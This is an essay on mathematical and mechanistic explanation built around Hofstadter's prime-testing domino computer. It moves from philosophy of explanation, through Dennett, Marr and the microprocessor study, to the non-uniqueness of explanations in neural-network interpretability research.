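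Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley tried to justify this kind of reasoning in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017). They propose changing one mathematical fact and keeping as much of the rest of mathematics as possible without contradiction. Physical things that share the structure of the mathematics then change along with it. If the thing to be explained changes too, the mathematical fact makes a difference to it.

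In real arithmetic, 7 × 91 is 637, so at step 641 the signal in the 7-loop is four dominoes into its next lap. If 7 × 91 were 641 instead, while 7 × 90 were still 630, and the loop followed this new arithmetic, its signal would finish lap 91 just as the input signal arrived. The gate would fire and the divisor stretch would fall, as Hofstadter would want. But that lap would last 11 steps, although the loop has seven dominoes and the signal takes one step for each, so something about the loop would have to be different. If every domino still knocked over the next in a single step, the signal would be four dominoes past its starting point at step 641, and the divisor stretch would stay standing.

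The answer depends on what we hold fixed. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley hold fixed the match between the arithmetic and the physical system. This is reasonable for someone who already thinks that the laps depend on the arithmetic, but a sceptic will say that it assumes the dependence from the start. Even if the method works, it doesn't show that 641's primality is a cause. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley wanted to show how mathematics can make a difference to an explanation, and didn't suggest that anyone could use mathematics to move a domino. Woodward had allowed for a similar kind of explanation. He mentioned the claim that planets can have stable orbits only in a space with the right number of dimensions. It implies what would happen if the number of dimensions were different, but nobody could intervene on that number, so he treated the claim as an explanation that doesn't name a cause.

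### Explaining without causing

Marc Lange's *Because Without Cause* (2017) is a long defence of such explanations. In one of his examples, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. Her failure no doubt has causes, but Lange thinks they are irrelevant to the explanation. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by three, and no mother could succeed, whatever she did and whatever the laws of nature were.

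The standing domino doesn't have this kind of necessity, even though 641 dominoes and a loop of seven look very much like strawberries and three children, because a draught could knock it over. Arithmetic guarantees only that a signal taking seven steps per lap can't finish a lap at step 641. This is Lange's sort of fact, and no improvement to the springs would change it. For the domino to stay standing, the gates must also respond only to signals that arrive together, the rows must be the right length, and there must be no draughts. The primality answer is therefore a mixed explanation, combining a piece of pure arithmetic with a lot of ordinary mechanics.

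The philosopher Alan Baker had already discussed a mixed case from nature in *Are There Genuine Mathematical Explanations of Physical Phenomena?* (2005). Some North American cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground and then emerge together. Biologists had proposed that prime cycles help them avoid periodic predators or avoid breeding with cicadas on a different schedule. A cicada that emerges every 12 years could meet a predator with a four-year cycle every time, but one with a 13-year cycle would meet it only once in 52 years. Baker argued that this explanation needs number theory, and that anyone who accepts it should therefore believe in numbers. This is close to Deutsch's argument from the domino. The explanation doesn't require numbers to act on insects. If it is right, predators killed more of the cicadas with less convenient cycles, so those cicadas left fewer descendants.

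The cicada example has many critics. Nobody has identified a predator with a suitable cycle, and in 2011 Juha Saatsi raised a more philosophical objection. He argued that physical facts about lengths of time explain the cicadas' life cycles, and that the numbers only represent those facts. One could show the same thing by laying sticks of different lengths end to end. In the domino computer, a string as long as seven dominoes would fit along the input row 91 times, with four dominoes left over. The strings for the other eight loops would also leave a remainder. On this view, nine facts about lengths explain why the domino stands, and "641 is prime" is a convenient way to imply all nine.

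Saatsi's objection seems right about a single run of the machine. It is less convincing about why the same domino stays standing for 146 inputs and falls for 693. One could measure each of those rows with nine pieces of string, but then it would look like a coincidence that the rows no string fit were exactly the ones with a prime number of dominoes. Explaining why nine strings are enough requires some number theory.

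One can also accept the primality answer as a causal explanation without treating primality as a cause. David Lewis argued in his essay *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The information can be very general, and it can be negative. To someone who knows what the machine is for, "Because 641 is prime" gives a lot of information about the history of the run. It implies that no loop found a divisor, that no gate fired, and that nothing ever started down the divisor stretch. On this account, the number helps describe the causes without being one of them. This is probably the easiest way to keep what is attractive about Hofstadter's answer, although he would surely have found it too modest.

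### Two uses of "because"

In 2017, Carl Craver and Mark Povich objected that Lange's examples also work backwards. If a mother did share her strawberries equally among three children, it follows just as strictly that she didn't have 23. But nobody would say that sharing them equally explains why she didn't have 23. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, so the arithmetic alone can't make one of them an explanation.

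The same reversal is useful with the domino computer. Somebody who doesn't know whether 641 is prime can run it to the end and say, "641 must be prime, because that domino never fell." This is a good use of "because", but it gives a reason to believe that 641 is prime rather than a reason why it is, since the number would still be prime if the machine broke.

The two uses are easy to confuse in mathematics because both can look like steps in a proof. In *On the word "because" in mathematics, and elsewhere*, the mathematician Barry Mazur (2017) warns that "A implies B" is very different from "A is the underlying reason for B". When people ask why a mathematical statement is true, he writes, they may mean "How do I understand that it is true?" The standing domino is also a poor answer to that question, because it can convince people that 641 is prime without showing them how the divisions came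 out. Nine short divisions on paper would help more. Even a proof may not be enough, since Mazur points out that someone can thoroughly understand a proof and still want to know why the result holds.

An observer can learn from the domino that 641 is prime and then, without circularity, explain the domino by saying that 641 is prime. In the same way, a person can learn from wet streets that it rained and then explain the wet streets by the rain. But rain wets streets, and the primality of 641 has no similar way of acting on a domino. So being able to infer from the domino that 641 is prime is no evidence that its primality caused anything.

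One of the two uses can also fail without the other. If someone runs the nine-loop machine on 841, the domino stands. An observer who has seen the machine get hundreds of smaller numbers right might reasonably believe that 841 is prime because the domino stands. But 841 is 29 squared, so it would be false that the domino stands because 841 is prime.

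## What does "because 641 is prime" leave out?

"Because 641 is prime" leaves out the fact that somebody arranged these dominoes to test for primes. Being prime can't be the whole reason a domino stays up, because the nine-loop machine's divisor stretch stays standing when the input is 641, which is prime, and also when it is 841, which isn't. A person who knows both that 641 is prime and that the dominoes were arranged to test for primes can work out that the domino will stay up for 641, but neither fact is enough alone.

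Hofstadter's observer doesn't know that the network tests for primes, because in the story nobody has said what it is for. An observer who asks why a domino isn't falling might reasonably fail to see how "Because 641 is prime" answers the question. A much better answer would be "This network tests for primes, and 641 is one." Hofstadter did write that only someone who notices and understands the arrangement can take the shortcut, but his preferred answer doesn't mention the arrangement.

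Primality explains very little of the pattern in which the dominoes fall, although Gupta and Pruthi write that it "explains the entire pattern of domino behaviors". A machine with a loop for every number from 2 to 640 would topple 410,240 dominoes by step 641, 64 times as many as the nine-loop machine, even though both test the same prime. If the machine works, we can tell from 641's primality which of two stretches will fall, but nearly everything else depends on how the builder chose to test the number.

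### Five machines that agree about 641

Suppose five builders each make a machine with an input row and a divisor stretch. Each one sets up 641 dominoes, tips the first, and sees the divisor stretch stay up.

The first builder uses full trial division. She makes a loop for every number from 2 to one less than the input, and adds loops whenever somebody wants to test a longer row. For 641 she needs 639 loops. Her divisor stretch stays standing because no number from 2 to 640 divides 641, which is what it means for 641 to be prime. The primality answer therefore works best for her design.

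The second builder has the nine-loop machine. His stretch stands because none of the nine primes from 2 to 23 divides 641. This must be so because 641 is prime, but some composite numbers meet the same condition. When he tries 841, the loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 are each exactly one domino into a new lap as the input signal arrives, because 840 is a multiple of all four. The loops of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 are 5, 9, 8, 5 and 13 dominoes in. No gate fires and the stretch stands, although 841 is 29 × 29. A loop of 29 dominoes would have finished its 29th lap at that step.

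The third builder relies on a theorem that Fermat stated in 1640, which implies that dividing $2^n$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 for any prime $n$ above 2. Her machine starts with 1 and doubles it $n$ times, subtracting $n$ whenever the total reaches $n$ or more. If the last total isn't 2, $n$ can't be prime, and the divisor stretch falls. (The input 2 needs separate treatment.) For 9, the totals are 2, 4, 8, 7, 5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so 9 isn't prime. The machine reaches this result without finding the divisor 3, so "divisor stretch" is a poor name for the stretch that falls.

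This machine's calculation is easy to check because Euler showed that 641 divides $2^{32}+1$. That means $2^{32}$ leaves the same remainder as −1 when divided by 641. Squaring gives a remainder of 1 for $2^{64}$, and raising that to the tenth power gives 1 for $2^{640}$. Doubling once more gives 2 for $2^{641}$, so the stretch stays standing.

The test also lets some composite numbers through, although someone in the nineteenth century had conjectured that only primes pass it. The smallest is 341, which is 11 × 31. Dividing $2^{10}$ by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, one more than 3 × 341. Since $2^{340}$ is the 34th power of $2^{10}$, it also leaves a remainder of 1, and doubling it gives a remainder of 2. The stretch therefore stands even though 341 is not prime.

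The fourth builder has a printed list of the primes up to 1,000. He lays a long row beside the input row, with a side row branching off at every composite number up to 1,000. Each side row leads to a gate that fires if the input signal arrives at the same moment as the side row's signal. For 641 the divisor stretch stands because he put no side row at that position, since 641 was on his list. If a printer had left 641 off the list, the stretch would have fallen. Primality matters here only because whoever compiled the list got it right. There are no side rows after 1,000, so the stretch also stands for 1,001, even though 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13.

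The fifth builder copied the nine-loop machine and then glued every domino in the divisor stretch to the floor. If she tries 637, the gates of the 7-loop and the 13-loop fire and their signals reach the divisor stretch, but the glued dominoes don't fall. The prime stretch stays up too, because the gates have blocked the signal that would have toppled it.

Because of the glue, her domino never falls, whatever the input, but the glue's role in the run with 641 is less obvious. No gate fires in that run, so nothing pushes the glued dominoes, and they would have stood without the glue. The primality of 641 still explains why no signal arrived, but it no longer affects whether the domino falls. Anyone who accepted it as the explanation would wrongly expect the stretch to fall for 637, which is not prime.

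Three more inputs are enough to tell the machines apart. All three are composite, so a machine that really tested for primes would topple its divisor stretch every time.

| Machine | Why the divisor stretch stands for 641 | 341 | 841 | 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial division | No number from 2 to 640 divides 641 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Nine loops | No prime from 2 to 23 divides 641 | Falls | Stands | Falls |
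| Fermat's test | $2^{641}$ leaves a remainder of 2 | Stands | Falls | Falls |
| Stored table | There is no side row at 641 | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Glued stretch | Glue, though no signal came either | Stands | Stands | Stands |

Two inputs could not have separated all five, because two runs have only four possible results between them.

In a test on every number from 2 to 1,000, the nine-loop machine and the Fermat machine would each be wrong three times. The nine-loop machine misses 841, 899 and 961, which have no prime factor below 29. The Fermat machine misses 341, 561 and 645. The last of these is obviously a multiple of 5, and the nine-loop machine catches it, but the Fermat machine never tries dividing by 5.

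### Why nine loops are enough up to 840

Someone could run the nine-loop machine on all 839 inputs from 2 to 840 and find that it was right every time, but still not know why it succeeded or whether it would work for 841. The square-root rule that cut the machine down to nine loops explains both. If a composite number $n$ equals $a \times b$, with $1 < a \le b$, then $a^2 \le n$, so $a$ and any prime factor of $a$ are no larger than $\sqrt{n}$.

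This is the arithmetical half of the correctness argument. The mechanical half is that a loop's gate fires exactly when the loop's length divides the input, apart from the first lap, which the machine ignores. Together they show that the nine-loop machine works for every input up to 840, including inputs nobody has tried.

The proof also explains why the machine first fails at 841. A composite number that gets past all nine loops has no prime factor below 29, so it must be at least 29 × 29. With an added loop of 29 dominoes, the first failure would be at 961, or 31 × 31. The first builder could use the same proof to remove 630 of her 639 loops before testing 641. She might understand perfectly how each loop worked without realizing she could do this.

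Fermat's test has a correctness argument too, but it covers only the primes. Each domino in a loop of $p$ dominoes, where $p$ is prime, can be black or white. That gives $2^p$ patterns, or $2^p-2$ without the all-black and all-white loops. If turning one of the remaining patterns domino by domino restored its starting appearance before a full turn, the pattern would have to consist of identical blocks repeated round the loop. A prime number of dominoes can be divided this way only into single dominoes, which would all be the same colour. So each remaining pattern belongs to a group of exactly $p$ patterns that turn into one another, and $2^p-2$ is a multiple of $p$.

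The argument doesn't work for 341 dominoes, because someone could paint a block of 11 and repeat it 31 times. But 341 still passes the test. The third machine's stretch stays standing for 341 even though the machine has doubled and subtracted correctly all 341 times. Someone who could follow every step might still wrongly believe that only primes pass.

### What there is to know about a machine

A person who knows a machine's function can predict its output as long as the machine is working. For the nine-loop machine, the stretch stands exactly when no prime up to 23, other than the input itself, divides the input. Someone who knows this can correctly predict that the stretch will stand for 841, even though 841 is 29 × 29 and so not prime. But they can't tell from the function what happens inside the machine, because a long stored table with the same mistakes would have the same function.

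The algorithm explains the machine's mistakes. If you know the lengths of its nine loops, you can expect it to fail on products of larger primes. You can also tell how much work a run takes, and why the full trial-division machine topples so many more dominoes. But to know whether the method is sound, you need the correctness argument, which shows why it works, how far you can trust it and, in this case, which loop to add next.

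None of this helps much with a loose domino. A person repairing the machine needs to know its implementation, meaning which rows connect to which gates, how quickly the springs reset the dominoes, and how hard a knock it takes to topple each domino. The implementation also explains effects unrelated to numbers, such as what a draught would do. Marr's three levels cover most of this.

The designer's purpose is easy to confuse with the function. Programs that search for the huge primes used in encryption usually first discard numbers with small prime factors, because this is quick, and then run a slower test on the rest. Suppose the second builder wanted his nine loops for that first step. Then the divisor stretch should stay standing when the input is 841, and adding a loop of 29 would be an optional improvement. If he wanted a machine that recognizes primes, the same result is a mistake.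 The dominoes, the algorithm and the function are the same in both cases, so you could not tell from a complete description of all three whether anything had gone wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes malfunctions from bugs. A machine malfunctions if it doesn't do what its program specifies, and a program contains a bug if it doesn't meet its own specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. The glued stretch is a malfunction, since the layout of the loops and gates requires the dominoes to fall for 637. The failure at 841 is more like a bug, because the machine follows its layout exactly and the layout isn't good enough. Neither the filter nor the prime tester needs repair at 841, but the prime tester should be redesigned.

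### When the machine breaks

People usually predict what a machine will do without thinking about its parts. Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called this taking the design stance. We assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, for example that a match will light when we strike it. From the physical stance, we work from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict the next move of a chess computer, Dennett's main example, by tracing the energy through its circuits until it typed something, but he called this "a pointless and herculean labor". Someone who wants to know what the domino computer will do with 641 has good reason to agree, because they would have to follow 6,410 topplings.

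Dennett pointed out that one can take the design stance at several levels of detail, depending on what one treats as the smallest working parts. The choice of level changes what one predicts the nine-loop machine will do with 841. Someone who thinks of the whole machine as a prime tester will expect the divisor stretch to fall, while someone who thinks of it as nine loops and some gates will correctly expect it to stand. Both assume that nothing is broken.

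The first person has also assumed that the design is good. Dennett associated this assumption with a third approach, the "Intentional" stance, in which a player who can't follow the chess program credits it with goals and information and asks what the best move would be. He warned that such predictions fail when the design has weaknesses. Using Hofstadter's answer to predict other runs carries the same risk. "It will stand if the number is prime, and fall otherwise" is a good rule for a well-designed machine, but this machine's domino also stands for 841, which isn't prime.

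Neither person could predict the effect of the glue. According to Dennett, only the physical stance lets us predict a malfunction, unless the designer intended the thing to fail. A design specifies what each part should do, but not the ways it might fail, which are far too many to list. A domino might be stuck, cracked, missing or half an inch out of line, and each fault could have a different effect on the signal.

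If one domino jams upright in the exit row from the 7-loop to its gate, the divisor stretch still falls for 637, because the 13-loop also catches that number. The loops of 2, 3 and 5 catch 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. The first wrong result comes at 49, which has no prime factor except 7, so the divisor stretch stays up and the prime stretch falls.

"Because 49 is prime" would be false, and from the fact that 49 is composite the owner can infer only that something is wrong. To find the fault, she can start at the divisor stretch and ask the local question. Its first domino never fell because the row before it never fell. That row never fell because no signal came from the gates, and on this input the signal should have come from the 7-loop's gate. The input signal did reach that gate, but nothing reached it along the exit row. She follows the exit row back towards the loop and finds a domino that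 stays up even though the one before it keeps falling. Here "because its predecessor never falls" is false for the first time, so she knows she has found the fault.

### Was the local answer myopic?

Hofstadter complained that the local answer only moves the question to another domino. That makes it useful to someone repairing the machine, because she learns from each answer where to look next and can stop when she reaches a domino that was hit but didn't fall. Dennett made a similar point about the chess computer, recommending the design stance for redesigning it and the physical stance for repairing it.

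Even when the machine works, an observer can learn from the chain of local answers. On the run with 641, the standing dominoes lead back from the divisor stretch to the nine gates, and at each gate the input signal arrived alone. So a third answer to the observer's question is "Because none of the loops was finishing a lap when the input signal arrived." This answer is about dominoes, but it doesn't just raise the same question about the previous domino, and the observer learns more from it about how the machine works than from either of the answers Hofstadter considered.

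Hofstadter's observer, though, wants to know why this domino *never* falls, not how to fix it. Robertson and Wilson describe a child who asks why something happened and gets an answer. Usually she accepts it or asks why *that* happened. Sometimes she understands the answer but frowns and repeats her first question, because she wanted an explanation on a different level. The owner with the jammed domino asks about the domino before it. The observer has been watching the whole machine and would probably repeat the question if told only about the preceding domino.

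Bas van Fraassen (1980) built a theory around cases like this in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He held that an explanation is an answer to a "why" question, and that the same words can express different questions. To know which question somebody is asking, we need to know the fact they want explained, the set of alternatives they have in mind, which he called the contrast-class, and the kind of reason they want. For example, somebody who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" could want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues).

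"How come that domino there is never falling?" has at least three possible contrasts. The observer may have seen the machine run with 637 and want to know why the domino fell then but not now. "Because 641 is prime" answers that well if the observer knows what the machine tests. Or the observer may want to know why this domino stands when one in the prime stretch has just fallen. Primality is not enough to explain that, since the input is 641 for both dominoes. They behave differently because signals reach one stretch from the gates and the other from the end of the input row. Hofstadter saw it as a strength of his answer that it explains both stretches, but for the same reason it can't by itself explain the difference between them. Finally, the observer may want to know why the domino is standing when it should have fallen, as with 49, and then the answer is the jam.

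The local answer also does well on one of van Fraassen's tests for comparing answers. One answer "screens off" another if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change how likely the event is. Once we know that the predecessor never fell, learning that 641 is prime doesn't make it any more likely that this domino stood. But if we know only that 641 is prime, we can't rule out a stray signal in the divisor stretch, so learning that the predecessor never fell does make it more likely that this domino stood. Van Fraassen thought that an answer that screens off another, without being screened off in return, is better in some respect.

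But he added that this counts against an answer only if its rival answers the same question. If the observer wants to know what about 641 keeps the domino up, the state of the preceding domino doesn't answer the question. He also noticed that when each state of a system fixes the next, any earlier state can explain the present one, and each such explanation is screened off by another that is equally good. This describes Hofstadter's row of dominoes quite well. Any domino in the chain is an acceptable answer, but there is no reason to prefer it to its neighbours unless something is broken.

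Hofstadter was right that the local answer is a poor one for his observer, but "myopic to the point of silliness" is too harsh as a general verdict. He partly conceded this with his example of the driver in the fog. The owner of the jammed machine can see everything in the room and still needs to go through the dominoes one by one.

If explanation depends on the question, a person might get any explanation they like by asking for the right kind of reason. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection in 1987. They said that van Fraassen had put no limits on what could count as relevant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Somebody could ask for reasons of "astral influence", and the positions of the planets would then explain the time of a person's death. A defender can reply that accepted science rules this out,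 but then we rely mostly on the science, and very little on the theory of questions, to tell good explanations from bad.

Van Fraassen's story about a tower has a related problem. A chevalier tells his guest that the tower's shadow is so long because the tower is so tall. That night a housemaid says that the tower is so tall because the chevalier wanted its shadow to cover a particular terrace. Van Fraassen meant the story to show that whether the height explains the shadow or the shadow explains the height can depend on the conversation. Kitcher and Salmon answered that the chevalier's *desire* for the shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. He had that desire before he built the tower.

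Explanations that cite the domino computer's purpose need the same correction. The builder laid the loop of seven because they wanted the stretch to fall for multiples of 7. Saying "there is a loop of seven so that the stretch will fall for 49" makes it sound as though a future event produced the loop. The builder's intention would still explain the loop in the jammed machine, where the stretch doesn't fall for 49.

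The domino computer therefore supports only a modest version of van Fraassen's view. People's interests determine which question they are asking, as most of his opponents would accept, but once the question is definite, the machine determines the answer. If an observer asks why the glued domino didn't fall for 637, the answer is the glue, even if the observer is interested in prime numbers.

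## Could someone work out what the machine does by watching the dominoes?

Someone who could choose the inputs and see every domino would probably work out what the nine-loop machine does. Hofstadter's observer has a harder job, because they see only one run, with the input 641, and haven't been told what the machine is for. Even a complete record of that run would leave a lot out.

The record would show how most of the dominoes are connected. Each domino falls one step after the domino that hit it, so the observer could trace the rows and find the nine loops. An observer who knows some arithmetic might guess from the loops' lengths that the machine has something to do with primes. But the divisor stretch stays standing during the run, so the record can't show what would make it fall, or whether anything could.

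An observer who tries every input from 2 to 30 would see the stretch stay standing for 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, which most people would recognize as the primes. The observer would then know the machine's function, at least up to 30, but might still be wrong about its algorithm, since machines that work quite differently can give the same results, as the five that agreed about 641 did.

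### Counting and breaking

An observer can misidentify the algorithm by looking for parts that behave differently when the result is different. The divisor stretch stands for 641 and falls for 637. Suppose the observer counts the laps each loop completes in the two runs before the input signal reaches the end of its row. The loops of 2, 3, 5 and 11 complete different numbers of laps, so the observer would pick them out, but they have nothing to do with the different result. The 7-loop and the 13-loop, which detect the divisors of 637, complete 91 and 49 laps respectively in both runs.

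Disabling parts of the machine can also mislead the observer. If they disable one loop at a time while testing 641, the result never changes, because none of the loops had found a divisor. The result never changes with 637 either, because the 7-loop and the 13-loop each find a divisor, so disabling one still leaves the other. After these 18 experiments, the observer could conclude that the machine doesn't need any of its loops. If they had tested 49 instead, only disabling the 7-loop would have changed the result, and they might have concluded that this loop's function was to detect 49.

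Testing every input from 2 to 840 would correct both mistakes, but it would make loops that do the same job look very unequal. The machine gets 141 of these numbers wrong without the 2-loop, but only three (529, 667 and 713) without the 23-loop.

A better experiment is to delay a signal. In the run with 641, the signal in the 7-loop is four dominoes past its starting point when the input signal arrives. If the observer delays the loop signal by four steps, the two signals meet, the gate fires and the divisor stretch falls, even though 641 is prime. This shows that the machine depends on signals arriving together. But an observer who thought of delaying one loop by exactly four steps would already have a good idea of how the machine works.

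### A processor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a similar investigation on a much larger machine. Many neuroscientists believed that they mainly lacked data, and that enough recordings and good software would reveal how the brain processes information. This belief is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answer, so Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip that engineers already understood.

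Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early game console used an almost identical chip. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, were connected. Jonas and Kording could use this wiring to simulate the chip and record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour, though they only simulated the chip as it started each game.

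They also described what a satisfying answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The part that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Many engineering students learn this hierarchy, so it was easy to judge how close each method came to it.

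Neuroscientists learn from patients and animals with damage to one part of the brain, so Jonas and Kording began with similar lesion experiments. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that such a transistor is, for example, a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two digits. A game may happen to need that job while it starts up, so naming the transistor after the game is the same mistake as speaking of a 49-loop.

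Jonas and Kording next plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, just as neuroscientists often plot how fast a nerve cell fires against some property of what an animal sees. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain brightnesses, and the curves closely resembled those from real nerve cells. But the five transistors they displayed had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness.

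Correlations were no more help. Most pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. They also tried Granger causality, a statistical method that counts one signal as a cause of another if its past helps to predict the other's future. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

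Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory, which are both real parts of how the chip works. But nobody could have used the patterns to reconstruct the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing, or to discover that the chip contained an adder. They concluded that their methods had revealed interesting structure but missed the chip's hierarchy.

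The study is good evidence that a complete record isn't enough, but weaker evidence that experiments can't succeed. Starting a video game uses many of a chip's abilities at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They also thought someone who understood binary numbers well might be able to find an adder by looking for one. They warned against generalizing too freely from a processor to a brain, but saw little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains.

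### Networks that nobody designed in detail

Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the engineers' account of the chip. No such account exists for a trained network. Its makers choose how many units it has, how the units connect and what counts as a good output, and training determines the rest. They can see everything inside it, repeat any run exactly and change any number. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to the position of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell, and cite the microprocessor study as a warning. They write that we understand each part of a network, but "we do not understand the system."

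*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers look for "features", the pieces of information a network represents, and for "circuits", the smallest parts of the network that can carry out a given task. Most work so far covers only fragments of a network.

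In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that it is badly mistaken to say we don't understand neural networks. They argue that we know the mechanism because people designed and built it, and that we also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function their makers want them to approximate. They point out that experts understand how many computing systems work even though nobody can predict or control what those systems do. They think that companies use the supposed mystery to sell their products, and that "understanding" has no technical meaning when people claim that nobody understands the networks.

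A blog post written in reply, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*, accepts much of this. In Marr's terms, it grants that we know what a network is for and how its parts work, but argues that we don't know the algorithm in between. Its main example is an ordinary chess program. A player who knows that the program looks only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. Knowing the rules of chess and how computer chips work wouldn't reveal this weakness.

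The post also answers an argument from Guest and colleagues' paper that someone who understands one unit of a network should also understand thousands of them. A single unit can compute very little, but a large enough network can approximate practically any function. So knowing how one unit works rules out hardly any of the algorithms the whole network might follow.

The reply is right about the algorithm. A person can know everything about how dominoes fall, and know that a machine is supposed to test for primes, without knowing whether it uses nine loops or a printed list. They also can't tell from the intended function alone which function the machine actually computes. The nine-loop machine, for example, gets 841 wrong. If a network only approximates its target, its users will often want to know where it fails.

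But Guest and colleagues are right that this is an ordinary kind of ignorance. Not knowing how many moves ahead a chess program looks is no reason to suspect that it has a mind, and the blog post also says that people shouldn't draw conclusions about consciousness from such gaps. Much of the dispute is about whether to say that someone "understands" a machine when they know its parts and purpose but not its algorithm.

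### Too many explanations

Both sides talk as if a network has one algorithm, whether or not we know what it is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual methods would pick out a single one. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A single unit can't compute this, but a few together can, in more than one way. One algorithm checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and gives 1 if either is true. Another checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and gives 1 if at least one is but not both.

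A person could build either algorithm out of dominoes, and a visitor could tell them apart by following the rows. In the network Méloux and colleagues used, every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next, so there are no separate rows to follow. The network had two inputs, two layers of three units each, and one output, which made it small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

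They first searched the network for circuits that could compute exclusive or on their own. They tested each candidate by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the activity of each unit in a circuit as the output of a logic gate, so that the gates together computed the right function. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

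Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched its steps. They tested each match with an interchange intervention. In the domino version, we run the nine-loop machine on 641, stop it as the input signal arrives, and move the signal in the 7-loop back to its starting point, where it would have been in a run with 637. If the 7-loop tests for divisibility by 7, the divisor stretch should now fall, and it does. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms this way. Both passed the test perfectly, and between them they matched the network in 159 different places.

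The problem got worse in larger networks. As the two middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one explanation from the circuit method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one from the algorithm method. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

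Having several explanations is sometimes harmless. For example, a circuit containing the 7-loop is enough to explain why the nine-loop machine topples its divisor stretch for 637, and so is another containing the 13-loop. These explanations don't conflict, because the machine detects both divisors. The two algorithms for exclusive or are more troubling, because they involve different intermediate steps and the tests gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

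Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They also doubted that using one more unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. Another option is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists, for instance, have two standard formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. An explanation that lets engineers predict and control a network may be good enough for them, even if other explanations would work as well.

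Large networks may also have fewer explanations than these results suggest. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Large language models do many things at once, which may lower the number, but they are also vastly bigger, which may raise it. Nobody can try every circuit in one of them to find out which effect is stronger.

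### A translation that does the work

To match an algorithm to a network, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. If the rule can be as complicated as they like, they can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

This can happen even with the domino computer. When the input signal arrives, the positions of the signals in the five smallest loops identify any input up to 840, because no two numbers below 2,310 leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. So someone who is allowed to do any calculation on the loop positions can work out that the input was 641, and then look up that 641 is the 116th prime. They could then claim that the machine works by finding each number's place in a list of primes, and that the loops store this place.

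The claim even predicts the results of interchange interventions correctly. If they move the signals in all nine loops to their positions for 637, which has no place in the list, the divisor stretch falls, as predicted. They could swap the positions for any two inputs from 100 to 840 and predict the result correctly every time. With smaller inputs, the first laps that the machine ignores interfere. Yet the list of primes is in the translation, and nothing in the machine has anything to do with the number 116.

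Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is general. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated and a few other conditions hold, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The most important of these conditions is that each layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input, as the loop positions do. The possible inputs must also be countable, as finite pieces of text are. Each layer must be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have enough units to match up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.

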